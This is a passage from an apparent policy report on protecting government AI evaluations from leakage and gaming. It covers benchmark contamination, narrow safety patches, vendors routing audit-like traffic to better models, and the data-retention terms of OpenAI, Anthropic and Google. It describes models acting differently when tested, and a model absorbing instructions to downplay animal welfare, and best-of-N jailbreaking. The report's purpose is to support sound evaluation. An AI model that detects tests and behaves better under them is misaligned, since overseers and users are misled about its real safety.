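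Spiesberger and colleagues tested something closer to the army's situation. They made either exact copies or semantic duplicates of benchmark items (the same problem in different words or a different setting) and had Claude Opus 4.5 write worked solutions. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of the items and tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, the duplicates raised performance as much as exact copies did, by 20% on both the seen and unseen halves. Performance on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. When they mixed in duplicates only at about the rate they had found in real training data, the gain was still around 15%.

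These results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models gained nothing on reworded problems. The most likely explanation is that the models learned different things in the two experiments. Schaeffer's models were tiny, could hardly solve any MATH problems to begin with, and saw the same text many times, so they could only memorise. Olmo 3 is a capable model and received worked solutions from a much stronger one, which can teach a method. Some of its gain on the unseen items may therefore come from the stronger model rather than from the leak.

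The rise on unseen items makes p harder to estimate. If the vendor has trained on similar ferry problems, the model will do as well on fresh problems written from last year's template as on the originals. If the army compares the two scores to check for a leak, it will wrongly conclude that nothing leaked. A better check tests the same skill in an unfamiliar form, for example by having the model find a mistake about ferry capacity in a written order.

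Whether this kind of practice distorts the results depends on what the army wants to measure. If the test prompts are close to what staff officers will type into the planning assistant, practice on similar prompts makes the model a better product. The score is misleading when the army takes it as evidence of a broader ability, such as planning under unfamiliar conditions.

### Safety tests and narrow repairs

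In a safety test, the score is often the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The same formula applies, with p as the refusal rate on new harmful requests and q as the refusal rate on harmful requests the vendor has seen.

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 attack prompts and the model refuses 60% of them. The vendor learns from its logs or the evaluator's report which 80 succeeded, adjusts its filter and releases an update. On a second run with the same 200 prompts, the model refuses 99%. On new prompts of the same kind, it refuses 62%. The vendor knew every prompt in the second run, so f is 1 and the inflation is 37 points. The error looks worse when stated as a failure rate, because the test shows 1% when the real rate is 38%. People who want to misuse the model will mostly encounter the 38% rate, since they don't know the evaluator's prompts.

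Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten publicly available safety filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while the smallest drop was 6.5 points. Young counts 1,300 of the 1,445 prompts as public, so f is about 0.9. The formula then gives an inflation of about 51 points, which, added to 33.8%, matches Qwen3Guard-8B's overall accuracy of 85.3%.

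That is a large gap, but contamination may explain only part of it. Young suspects that the filters' developers trained on the public prompts but does not show that they did. The two groups of prompts also differ in other ways. Many of the new ones present a harmful request as research or business, which makes the harm harder to spot. Nearly all the new prompts should be refused, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations that a filter only had to let through.

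Safety material that enters training data can also change how a model behaves. Anthropic found that the training data of Claude Opus 4 included about 150,000 publicly released transcripts from one of its own experiments. In the experiment, researchers told a model, among other things, to play down concerns about animal welfare on behalf of a fictional food company. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had received those instructions. Anthropic largely removed the behaviour with further training, but it could no longer rely on evaluations related to the experiment. A log of a government's safety tests would contain similar material.

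The purpose of testing is often to fix what it finds, but after a fix, the old prompts no longer reliably measure how often the model fails. They still work as a regression test, which checks that the fix remains in place after the next update. To judge the fix, the evaluator has to find out whether the vendor corrected the underlying weakness or only the model's responses to those prompts.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the French defence ministry's AI agency, propose a way to estimate this distortion in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 jailbreaks, prompts that had got one of eight open models to give usable help with something harmful. For each jailbreak, a language model writes 29 related prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request in a different form: ten are paraphrases, two are translations, and seven have altered punctuation, capitals or spelling.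 The other ten are harmless, with five copying the original's structure and five reusing its alarming words.

After the repair, the tester counts how many of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) the model refuses, and how many of the ten harmless ones it still answers. After a real repair, both counts should be high. If the model refuses only the original and four variants but answers all ten harmless prompts, the vendor has mostly repaired the test item. If it refuses all 20 harmful prompts but also seven of the harmless ones, the vendor has blocked a topic.

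Canesse and colleagues used this to test four techniques that change a model's internal signals while it runs. Some patches that stopped the harmful variants also made the model refuse many harmless prompts but barely changed its MMLU score, so a vendor that checked only general benchmarks could overlook the damage. An army would notice it in use, for example if the model refused to help plan a route around a minefield because the request contained the word "minefield".

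These patches required access to the model's internals, and the results don't show how commercial vendors repair their products. But the testing method needs only prompts and answers, so an evaluator can use it through an API. The evaluator should write the related prompts after the vendor finishes the repair, because any sent earlier are also known to the vendor. It still needs some entirely new attacks, because all 19 variants make the same request and a patch could stop all of them without stopping a different trick.

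### Serving the evaluator's traffic differently

Fresh prompts protect an evaluator only if the model answering them is the one customers get. A vendor could recognise the evaluator's requests and send them to a better model, allow them more computing time or apply stricter filters.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for companies that host other developers' models. The host advertises an expensive model but serves most customers a cheaper one. To avoid discovery, it checks incoming prompts against known benchmark questions by exact text, hash or similarity of meaning, and sends matches to the advertised model. It could also use the advertised model more often when requests look like an audit. The paper analyses these as possible attacks and does not claim to have found a host using them.

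Volkswagen did something similar when it sold cars with software that inferred from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure whether the car was undergoing an official emissions test. Outside the test, the software let the emission controls underperform. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that an AI developer would not need such clever software. The developer usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model, whereas Volkswagen no longer controlled the cars it had sold.

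This is right for a government evaluator, because the vendor already knows which account is the evaluator's. The vendor can give that account special treatment without storing any prompts, so a promise to delete prompts or not to train on them offers no protection against it. In the formula, f is 1, because the special treatment affects every item, including those the evaluator wrote that morning. If extra computing time raises the score from 60% to 68%, the inflation is the full 8 points.

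The difference can also have an innocent cause. A government account may run on less crowded servers, the vendor may forget to apply an update to the special version, or the evaluator may have asked for a model without refusals. In each case the score applies to a model that ordinary users don't get. Singh and colleagues note the same weakness in Chatbot Arena, which did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available through the public API. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would let an evaluator match the tested model to the released one without learning how either works, though this would still depend on the vendor labeling its models honestly.

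A model may also react to signs of a test without any decision by the vendor. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that training pressure alone can produce this behaviour, and cites several documented cases in which models acted differently under evaluation. An evaluator can respond by making the prompts more realistic, but this does not help if the vendor recognises the account.

### Whether vendors would cheat

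Vendors have good reasons not to cheat on a government's test. A company that trained on a defence customer's private questions would risk the contract and its reputation, and dozens of employees might know about it. There is also some public evidence of good faith. Anthropic itself disclosed the AIME leak and the 150,000 transcripts, and OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that its own models had been exposed to some of the problems.

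But those disclosures also show that leaks happen to companies that try to prevent them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), many of whom work at Google, make this point in *Double Blind Evals*. They distinguish deliberate from accidental leakage, and doubt that trust, contracts and policies against logging can fully prevent the accidental kind. A vendor can also train its model on similar items without acting in bad faith. For example, an engineer who hears that customers struggle with ferry problems might add some to the training data as part of ordinary product work.

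Vendors also have an incentive to look good in tests. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. The Arena's rules allowed companies to do this and publish only their best result. A defence contract could be worth far more than a place on a leaderboard. On balance, accidental inclusion and practice on similar items still seem much more likely than deliberate training or special treatment. This is a judgement about incentives, and the evidence for it is thin because outsiders normally can't see what a vendor does with its logs. The experiments suggest that accidental inclusion and practice on similar items usually have smaller effects than the 35-point gap in the army example.

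Some testers already take precautions without accusing anyone. Bucknall and colleagues report that the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, evaluated OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from commercial APIs.

An evaluator can often decide without knowing the vendor's motive. In the worst case, the model got all 180 old prompts right only because they had leaked. The reported score s is then f + (1 − f)p, where f is the share of prompts that leaked and p is the true score, so p = (s − f)/(1 − f). For the army's 70.5%, this gives (0.705 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 58%. The calculation does not allow for special treatment of the account or for practice that also raised the score on the new prompts. If the army can rule those out, a model that needs 55% to be useful has passed even if the vendor cheated on every old prompt. If it needs 65%, the army should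 drop the old prompts and score the model on the 420 new ones.

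## Reading a vendor's zero-data-retention terms

Most of the ways a test can leak into a later score begin with a stored copy of the prompts. If the vendor had deleted the army's 600 prompts as soon as it answered them, nobody could have trained on them, even by accident, and the army could worry much less about reusing old items. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a vendor promises to do roughly that. ZDR doesn't stop the vendor from treating the evaluator's account differently, and it can't erase what an employee remembers.

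OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all attach conditions and exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR), and these affect a government that tests for dangerous capabilities more than a bank that summarises contracts. The terms have changed quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its strongest models. In August, OpenAI announced a monitoring system meant to let it keep offering ZDR, and Anthropic announced a similar one about two weeks later. An evaluator should save a dated copy of the terms on the day a test begins, because the web page may have changed by the time a question comes up.

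### Who can get it

Customers without a special arrangement should assume that the vendor keeps their prompts for about a month. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. *Your data*, its page on how the API handles customers' data, allows a longer period if the law requires it or if it is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". OpenAI presumably judges what is reasonably necessary, so 30 days is not a firm limit.

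Anthropic's default is less clear. Anthropic states in its API documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. But the "standard data retention" setting in its console, where customers manage their accounts, means 30 days. An evaluator without a ZDR arrangement should plan for 30 days of retention.

OpenAI offers two alternatives to its default data retention, both of which require its prior approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but leaves every API feature available, including those that store data. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps content out of the logs, and it stops the main chat services from saving answers for later use.

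ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring differ in how they handle "store", a setting that controls whether OpenAI's Responses service saves response data. The service, one of the main ways to query OpenAI's models, normally saves this data for at least 30 days. Under ZDR, OpenAI treats the setting as off even if the tester's program asks for it to be on. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI keeps the data for the standard period if an ordinary request leaves the setting out. A tester who forgot to turn it off would keep all 600 answers out of the abuse logs but still leave them on OpenAI's servers for at least 30 days.

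Zero-data-retention (ZDR) approval applies to a particular account, and testers can end up outside it without noticing. OpenAI lets administrators choose a different retention control for each project, and one of the options is "None". Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each account, which it calls an "organization", so if a contractor opens a new one for the test, it starts without ZDR. Anthropic also excludes anything typed into its console, so if an officer pastes a failed prompt into the console's playground to see what went wrong, ZDR doesn't cover that prompt.

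Whether Google can log a government's prompts depends largely on how the government bought the service. For most of its own models, Google Cloud may log prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, but only for customers who accepted the standard online terms. Customers with a negotiated Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. Two offices in the same ministry could therefore send identical prompts to the same model, and Google might be allowed to log only one office's prompts because the two have different contracts.

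### What it covers

ZDR covers only some API features. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, it excludes uploaded files, batches and vendor-hosted agents, as the inventory of the planning test showed. OpenAI also excludes fine-tuning, in which a customer uses its own examples to train the model further, and keeps the fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it. AISI asked vendors for fine-tuning access. An evaluator that fine-tunes a model to test whether its safeguards can be removed has to upload examples of harmful answers, which may be the most sensitive material in the test.

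Testers are also likely to run into the exclusion for Anthropic's code execution tool. This tool runs the model's programs in containers on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic keeps the containers' data for up to 30 days. If the model instead runs its programs on the evaluator's own computer through Anthropic's bash tool, ZDR covers the exchange. The two set-ups can look almost the same in a test report.

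"Retention" has a narrower meaning in these terms than in ordinary speech. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on a disk or in other lasting storage, after it has returned the answer. A copy in working memory doesn't count. Anthropic's prompt cache holds a processed form of the prompt in memory for a limited time, and the company still lists it as fully eligible for ZDR. OpenAI goes slightly further and counts its Responses service as eligible, with listed limitations, including a background mode that writes the answer to disk for about ten minutes so the customer's program can collect it.

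ZDR removes "customer content" from OpenAI's abuse logs, but OpenAI does not list the classifier scores in those logs among the things it removes. On a plain reading, OpenAI could discard the question about the drone and the jammer but keep the high weapons score that a classifier gave the exchange. The services agreement defines customer content, so the evaluator has to read it alongside the web page.

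A vendor's terms on where it stores data are separate from its terms on retention. A British ministry can ask OpenAI to store its content in the United Kingdom, but it must first get approval for one of the two monitoring alternatives and sign an amendment. Even then, OpenAI offers only storage in Britain, not processing, so the model may run in another country, where OpenAI may store the content temporarily.

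### What survives deletion

A stored object can stay on a vendor's servers after the customer deletes it. OpenAI's older Assistants service removes objects 30 days after the customer deletes them and keeps undeleted objects indefinitely. An evaluator that clears its account on the last day of a test should therefore assume the items remain on OpenAI's servers for another 30 days.

The vendor's deletion also doesn't cover data sent to other companies. If the model calls a remote tool server run by another company, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the model sent. Nor does deletion undo what the vendor did with the text before deleting it. If an analyst wrote a new filter rule after reading a flagged prompt, the rule stays in the product after the prompt is deleted and affects the evaluator's next safety score.

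Whether a vendor's promise about training covers its safety classifiers can depend on the wording. For each kind of abuse log it keeps, Google Cloud says it won't use the data to train or fine-tune "any AI/ML models". That should cover the many safety classifiers that are machine-learning models. Anthropic promises not to use retained data for "model training" without permission, which could mean only training Claude. An evaluator concerned that a vendor might tune against the test should ask whether the vendor's safety filters count as models.

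### Flagged content

OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. Very few military tests would trigger this exception, but it shows that the vendor's software examines traffic under ZDR and that the vendor can keep a single item while discarding the rest.

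Anthropic's exception is much wider. If its automated safety systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may retain the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. This hardly matters for most businesses, because their traffic rarely looks dangerous, but a test of dangerous capabilities consists largely of requests these systems are designed to flag, such as how to break into a network or make a toxin.

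Suppose the classifiers flag 1% of the army's 600 planning prompts and 70% of the 200 tasks in a hacking test. These rates are invented, but the contrast is realistic. Under the same ZDR contract, Anthropic could keep 6 planning prompts and 140 hacking tasks. If the evaluator reuses both tests in full, f, the share of items that could have leaked, is at most 0.01 for the planning test and 0.7 for the hacking test. A model with a true score of 60% could then gain at most 0.4 points on planning and 28 points on hacking. A gain close to 28 points is unlikely because Anthropic promises not to train on retained data, but the ZDR contract itself does little to lower that maximum.

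Agent tests make this worse because every step can be flagged. If each step of a 40-step task has a 2% chance of a flag, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The steps of a real task are related, so the true figure would be different. A late step also contains the whole history of the task, so a flag there would let Anthropic keep nearly all of it.

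Good testing practice can also look like an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. To check a repair, the *PatchBench* method uses 19 variations of one harmful request. Evaluators also repeat items to measure how much the answers vary. A classifier that sees only the traffic cannot reliably tell evaluators from attackers unless the vendor has made special arrangements for the account.

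### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Until 2026, vendors could largely reconcile ZDR with abuse monitoring by judging each request separately and then discarding it. Anthropic and OpenAI now both argue that this approach misses the most serious misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question might come from an ordinary network administrator, but together they could be part of an attack.

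According to Anthropic's safety roadmap, the company's leaders received an internal report on March 29, 2026 about how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. On June 9, Anthropic introduced a rule that it keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days for "Covered Models", which it considers substantially more capable than earlier models and riskier if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic added the most recent pair on November 9. Zero data retention is still available for older models.

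By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged, and the system logs each access. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

An evaluator is unlikely to fall under this rule by accident. When an account with ZDR sends a request to Claude Fable 5, the API returns an error. To use the model, an administrator has to turn on 30-day retention for one workspace, a subdivision of the account, and accept the terms. The other workspaces keep ZDR. This is a better safeguard than Anthropic provides for features excluded from ZDR, which work without returning such an error.

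In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that its decision to require data retention would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. This argument is reasonable for customers in general, but weaker for a government test office, because the vendor already knows who is asking and why, and a stolen password is probably the main way a real attacker could appear in the traffic. The rule still creates an awkward choice for evaluators, because the models they most need to test are now the ones with compulsory retention.

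As an exception, eligible customers can use the three Fable models with ZDR "for their own internal business applications" until Anthropic's new monitoring system is ready. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts customers it considers eligible, and others can apply. It is debatable whether a government's capability test counts as an internal business application, so an evaluator should get the answer in writing. The exception does not cover the Mythos models, and it changes only the storage and review of data. Real-time classifiers still check every request.

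### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic is preparing a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that keeps the 30-day record but leaves it with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 1, 2026) describes storing the record in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

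This is attractive for an army because its own security officers, with the right clearances, would read its flagged prompts. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, although the cloud provider bills for the storage.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one. An evaluator that turned on only customer-owned storage would have its data in its own account but might not have ruled out human review. Anthropic also says that no human review by its employees "is required", which is weaker than a promise that none will happen. The announcement is much more specific about what the customer receives than about what Anthropic learns when its systems raise a flag.

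Anthropic planned to introduce Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases and make it broadly available later in the autumn. The company's list of Covered Models, which includes the November 9 additions, still describes the rollout in the future tense. An evaluator planning a test in December 2026 should ask Anthropic about the product but base its plans on the 30-day rule or the temporary exemption.

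### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI is further along in addressing the same problem. On August 19, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, a way to detect patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff see the content. The company said it would begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The consultancy Convective reports in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that a phased rollout to API customers began on September 22. OpenAI's data terms now refer customers to an appendix of the white paper for details of another of the company's retention arrangements.

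Suppose an evaluator sends the jammer question under ZDR with Private Safety Processing. It has already set up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft account, perhaps with an encryption key that it controls. The model answers, and OpenAI's classifiers check the exchange in isolation, as before. Most exchanges may go no further. But if a classifier refers this one for closer attention, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the question and answer and writes them to the evaluator's storage for 30 days. The evaluator must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and the record's location, but no copy of the record.

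Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If thirty questions about jamming, radio direction-finding and drone frequencies look like preparation for an attack, the systems raise an alert. The evaluator gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. According to Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its own key alone when the evaluator's key is in place.

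This is an improvement for an evaluator that worries about OpenAI's staff reading its test, but it creates new problems. The evaluator now has to protect a second copy of its most sensitive items, held in a commercial cloud account. A series of severe alerts about cyber operations from a known government account also reveals to OpenAI what the government is testing. Because prompts are sampled, even a harmless one can end up in the store.

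Appeals could be the hardest part. If OpenAI restricts the account because of an alert, the evaluator can explain itself or share the flagged content. OpenAI's staff can't see that content unless the evaluator shows it to them, so the most convincing defence would be to disclose the test items that the arrangement was protecting. A government customer could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on how the vendor will handle alerts on its account.

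The design also depends on a system, designed by OpenAI, that decrypts the exchanges to compare them. The claim that employees cannot see the content covers only people and their access to keys, so the customer still has to trust that the program sends out only the category and severity. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, acknowledges that designs of this general kind have unsolved difficulties, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. After an update, a program that used to release only those two facts could release more. One way to detect such a change is to use secure enclaves with attestation, in which the hardware provides a signed statement of which software is running.

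OpenAI lists plain ZDR and ZDR with Private Safety Processing as separate arrangements. It was also developing a version that would store content on OpenAI's own machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. An evaluator with "ZDR" in its contract has to find out which arrangement applies.

### Google's terms, and a comparison

For most of its own models, Google Cloud keeps suspicious prompts that need investigation for up to 90 days, which is longer than OpenAI's usual period. This applies only to customers on the online terms. Authorised employees may read the prompts.

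Google treats its Google Frontier Models differently, and currently lists only one, the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log any prompt or answer for up to 30 days, in storage inside the customer's environment. Its software also creates anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments of text that can be used to recognise similar prompts. Google says these logs meet ZDR standards for customers with a Master Agreement, because they stay in the customer's environment and no human reviews them. Most people would not take "zero retention" to include a 30-day log that the vendor's software analyses.

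Google applies its strictest terms to certain models from other companies, which it groups under the name Advanced AI. These include all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and both Google and the vendor may run automated tools on them. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google, the customer must also agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data there, but an evaluator that chose Google to keep its prompts away from Anthropic should ask how the sharing works before sending any.

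On Google's platform, a customer that wants fewer refusals can end up with more logging. Recent versions of Claude Opus fall under Google's Advanced AI terms only when the customer uses them through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for security work. AISI's request for models without trained-in refusals suggests that government evaluators will often want the more permissive version, so they may be subject to the additional logging.

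| Service | Default period | ZDR availability | Main exceptions | What the vendor still receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | With approval | Suspected child-abuse images; excluded features; legal duties | Metadata; under Private Safety Processing, alert category and severity |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days | Temporary, for selected customers of the Fable models | Flagged content, up to 2 years; legal duties | Full content under the standard rule; under the temporary option, results of real-time classifiers |
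| Anthropic, other models | Assume 30 days | On request | Flagged content, up to 2 years; excluded features; legal duties | Flagged content and some technical data |
| Google, most of its own models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Master Agreement customers exempt from this logging | Frontier Models, up to 30 days | Classifier results |
| Google, Advanced AI from other vendors | Everything, up to 30 days | For some models, if the vendor approves | Some features may not allow an opt-out | Logs open to automated analysis by Google and the vendor |

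In every row, the serving side also receives the full text of each query while the model is answering it.

### Who may change the terms

A customer's ZDR approval can end while the contract continues. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for particular customers with advance written notice. It can then move the customer to Private Retention, under which it stores content but humans normally don't review it. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can impose Safety Retention, which allows both storage and human review of flagged content.

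Hundreds of attack prompts from one account would look like severe risk activity to an automated system, so a government evaluator could lose its zero-data-retention protection partway through a test because of the prompts it had already sent. The requirement for advance notice helps only if the notice reaches someone who can stop the test. If it goes to the contractor's billing department, the evaluator may send the remaining prompts under the new terms.

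Anthropic has kept similar freedom. It can designate more Covered Models whenever it decides their capabilities warrant it, and it can change or withdraw the temporary ZDR option, including in response to misuse. An army that tested a Claude model under ZDR in May 2026 and wanted to run the same held-back test items on Fable 5 in June would have had to accept 30 days' retention, find another way to run the test, or give up the comparison.

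A customer's own staff can also change the retention terms. Google asks for consent to its Advanced AI terms once per project, and anyone with the right administrative permission can give it by confirming that they have authority to bind the organization. An engineer in a hurry could accept 30-day logging for a whole test programme. Google lets administrators restrict that permission, and a test office should do so before it creates the project.

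### When a court overrides deletion

Legal duties override all these promises. A court may order a company to preserve records that could be evidence in a lawsuit (often called a legal hold) and to hand them over to the other side. In The New York Times v. OpenAI, a copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that OpenAI also had to produce 20 million user chats in the lawsuit. Those users were not parties to the case. A court could likewise order a vendor to preserve or hand over a government's test queries in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the government.

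ZDR helps here because a vendor can't hand over text it never stored. Thirty-day retention gives much less protection, since a legal hold that arrives on day 29 can require the vendor to keep the prompts for as long as the case lasts. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have only its index and alerts to produce, and a litigant who wanted the prompts would probably have to seek them from the government that holds them.

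ZDR offers less protection against an order that covers future traffic. Anthropic says it may retain data where the law requires it, even under a ZDR arrangement, and a court could in principle order a vendor to start keeping traffic that it normally discards. Whether the order covers a particular evaluator would depend on its wording. The evaluator may not find out in time to stop sending prompts unless its contract requires the vendor to notify it promptly where the law allows.

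## Negotiating terms for government evaluators

A government evaluator can ask for more than the standard terms offer, including prompt notice of court orders. It can cite a European code of practice, vendors' statements about outside testers, and American purchasing rules as precedents. None of these was written for an army testing a model before deciding whether to buy it, so the evaluator should get the terms it needs into a signed agreement before it sends the first prompt.

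### The EU Code of Practice

The most useful published commitment is one sentence in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter covers tests by independent outside evaluators. Companies that sign the Code promise not to undermine these tests by keeping or analysing the inputs and outputs without "express permission from the evaluators".

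The ban on analysis goes further than zero data retention (ZDR), which limits only storage. Read literally, the ban would require a vendor to get the evaluator's permission even to run a safety classifier on a test prompt. A vendor could argue that the sentence forbids only analysis that undermines the test, and that a classifier score it discards immediately does no harm. The wording allows both readings. However, it refers only to inputs and outputs, so a vendor could keep a billing ledger like the one in the planning example.

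The appendix covers "systemic" risks, and the Code lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A government institute's test of an unreleased model's hacking ability, done as part of the vendor's own risk assessment, fits the appendix well. The army's 600 planning prompts almost certainly fall outside it. Its 200 hacking tasks are harder to classify because they concern a listed risk, but if the army runs them on its own initiative after the model's release, the vendor can argue that they are not part of the assessment the Code describes.

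Signatories to the Code may skip outside tests if the new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and still couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise and their own information security procedures, and must agree to protect any confidential business information they receive. In return, they should get adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. A test office can cite this figure in a negotiation even when the Code doesn't strictly apply.

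The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Appendix 3.5. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may comply with the AI Act in ways other than following the Code. For those that sign, the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. These powers give the promise some force, but the appendix gives the evaluator no remedy of its own. An army that found its prompts in a signatory's logs could complain to the Commission's AI Office, but it would probably need a contract with the vendor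 to claim compensation.

### What vendors have said about evaluators' traffic

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked vendors whether they log and retain outside evaluators' queries during pre-release tests. OpenAI replied that zero data retention (ZDR) was available on request, "if technically feasible", but was not always possible for new models or products. The offer is therefore least certain for unreleased models, which are often the ones a government most wants to test.

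For a later edition of its safety index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai neither log nor retain evaluators' inputs and outputs. The three answers are identical and match a multiple-choice option in the earlier questionnaire, so the companies seem to have picked the answer from a list. That is weaker evidence than a contract or a description of how they configure their servers. But in the earlier survey, Z.ai (then listed as Zhipu AI) had said it would ask evaluators whether it could keep records, and xAI had reported no outside testing before release. Both may have changed their practice between the surveys.

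Even a vendor that logs nothing will see the test items if a government hands over its full results and test materials. The same entry for Google DeepMind says that its own experts received "all analyses, raw data, and evaluation materials" from outside testers and rated the severity of the model's outputs. According to OpenAI's survey reply, results from tests before release fall under a non-disclosure agreement, and the evaluator needs OpenAI's approval to publish them. A ministry that signs such an agreement should make sure that it can still share the results with other agencies.

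Anthropic's position is harder to establish. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's Transparency Hub, a public site about its models, describes external evaluations as using API access "with zero-data-retention settings". That description leaves open whether Anthropic also waives the usual exception for flagged content, which matters a lot in a hacking test. The description also predates the company's June 2026 rule requiring 30 days' retention for its strongest models. It is unclear from the published terms for those models whether government evaluators are exempt.

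As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic needs an evaluator's express permission to store test traffic that Appendix 3.5 covers. But an administrator has to turn on 30-day retention and accept the terms before using Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic could argue that doing so gives permission. An evaluator that wants to keep the Code's protection should get a written statement that accepting the standard terms does not count as permission under Appendix 3.5. It should also ask Anthropic whether the 30-day rule applies to the exact model it plans to test.

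### The CAISI and AISI agreements

The American and British institutes have presumably negotiated many of these points already, but outsiders know little about the terms they obtained. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow tests before and after a model's public release. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI renegotiated to follow the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

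These facts concern what the government may do with the models. They do not cover how long a vendor may keep the government's prompts, whether the vendor's classifiers run during a test, or whether the people who receive the results also work on the next model. Neither institute appears to have published its testing contracts. The UK's AISI requested "non-logging guarantees" in 2024, but the request does not show which companies agreed.

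American officials may not want to depend on contracts alone. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Technical protection would be less necessary if the agreements had already solved the problem, although the work may also be meant to protect the vendors' secrets.

A defence test office that can't see existing contracts can ask the institute in its own government what terms it received. In the United States, it may also be able to join one of the institute's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies. That could spare it a separate negotiation over a hacking test. Joining a test would help less with the planning assistant, because the institute looks for dangerous capabilities, while the army wants to know whether the software can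 schedule ferries.

### American purchasing rules

The US government has three main sets of rules that could protect its data when it buys AI. They protect data under a contract, so a test run before any purchase may fall outside all of them.

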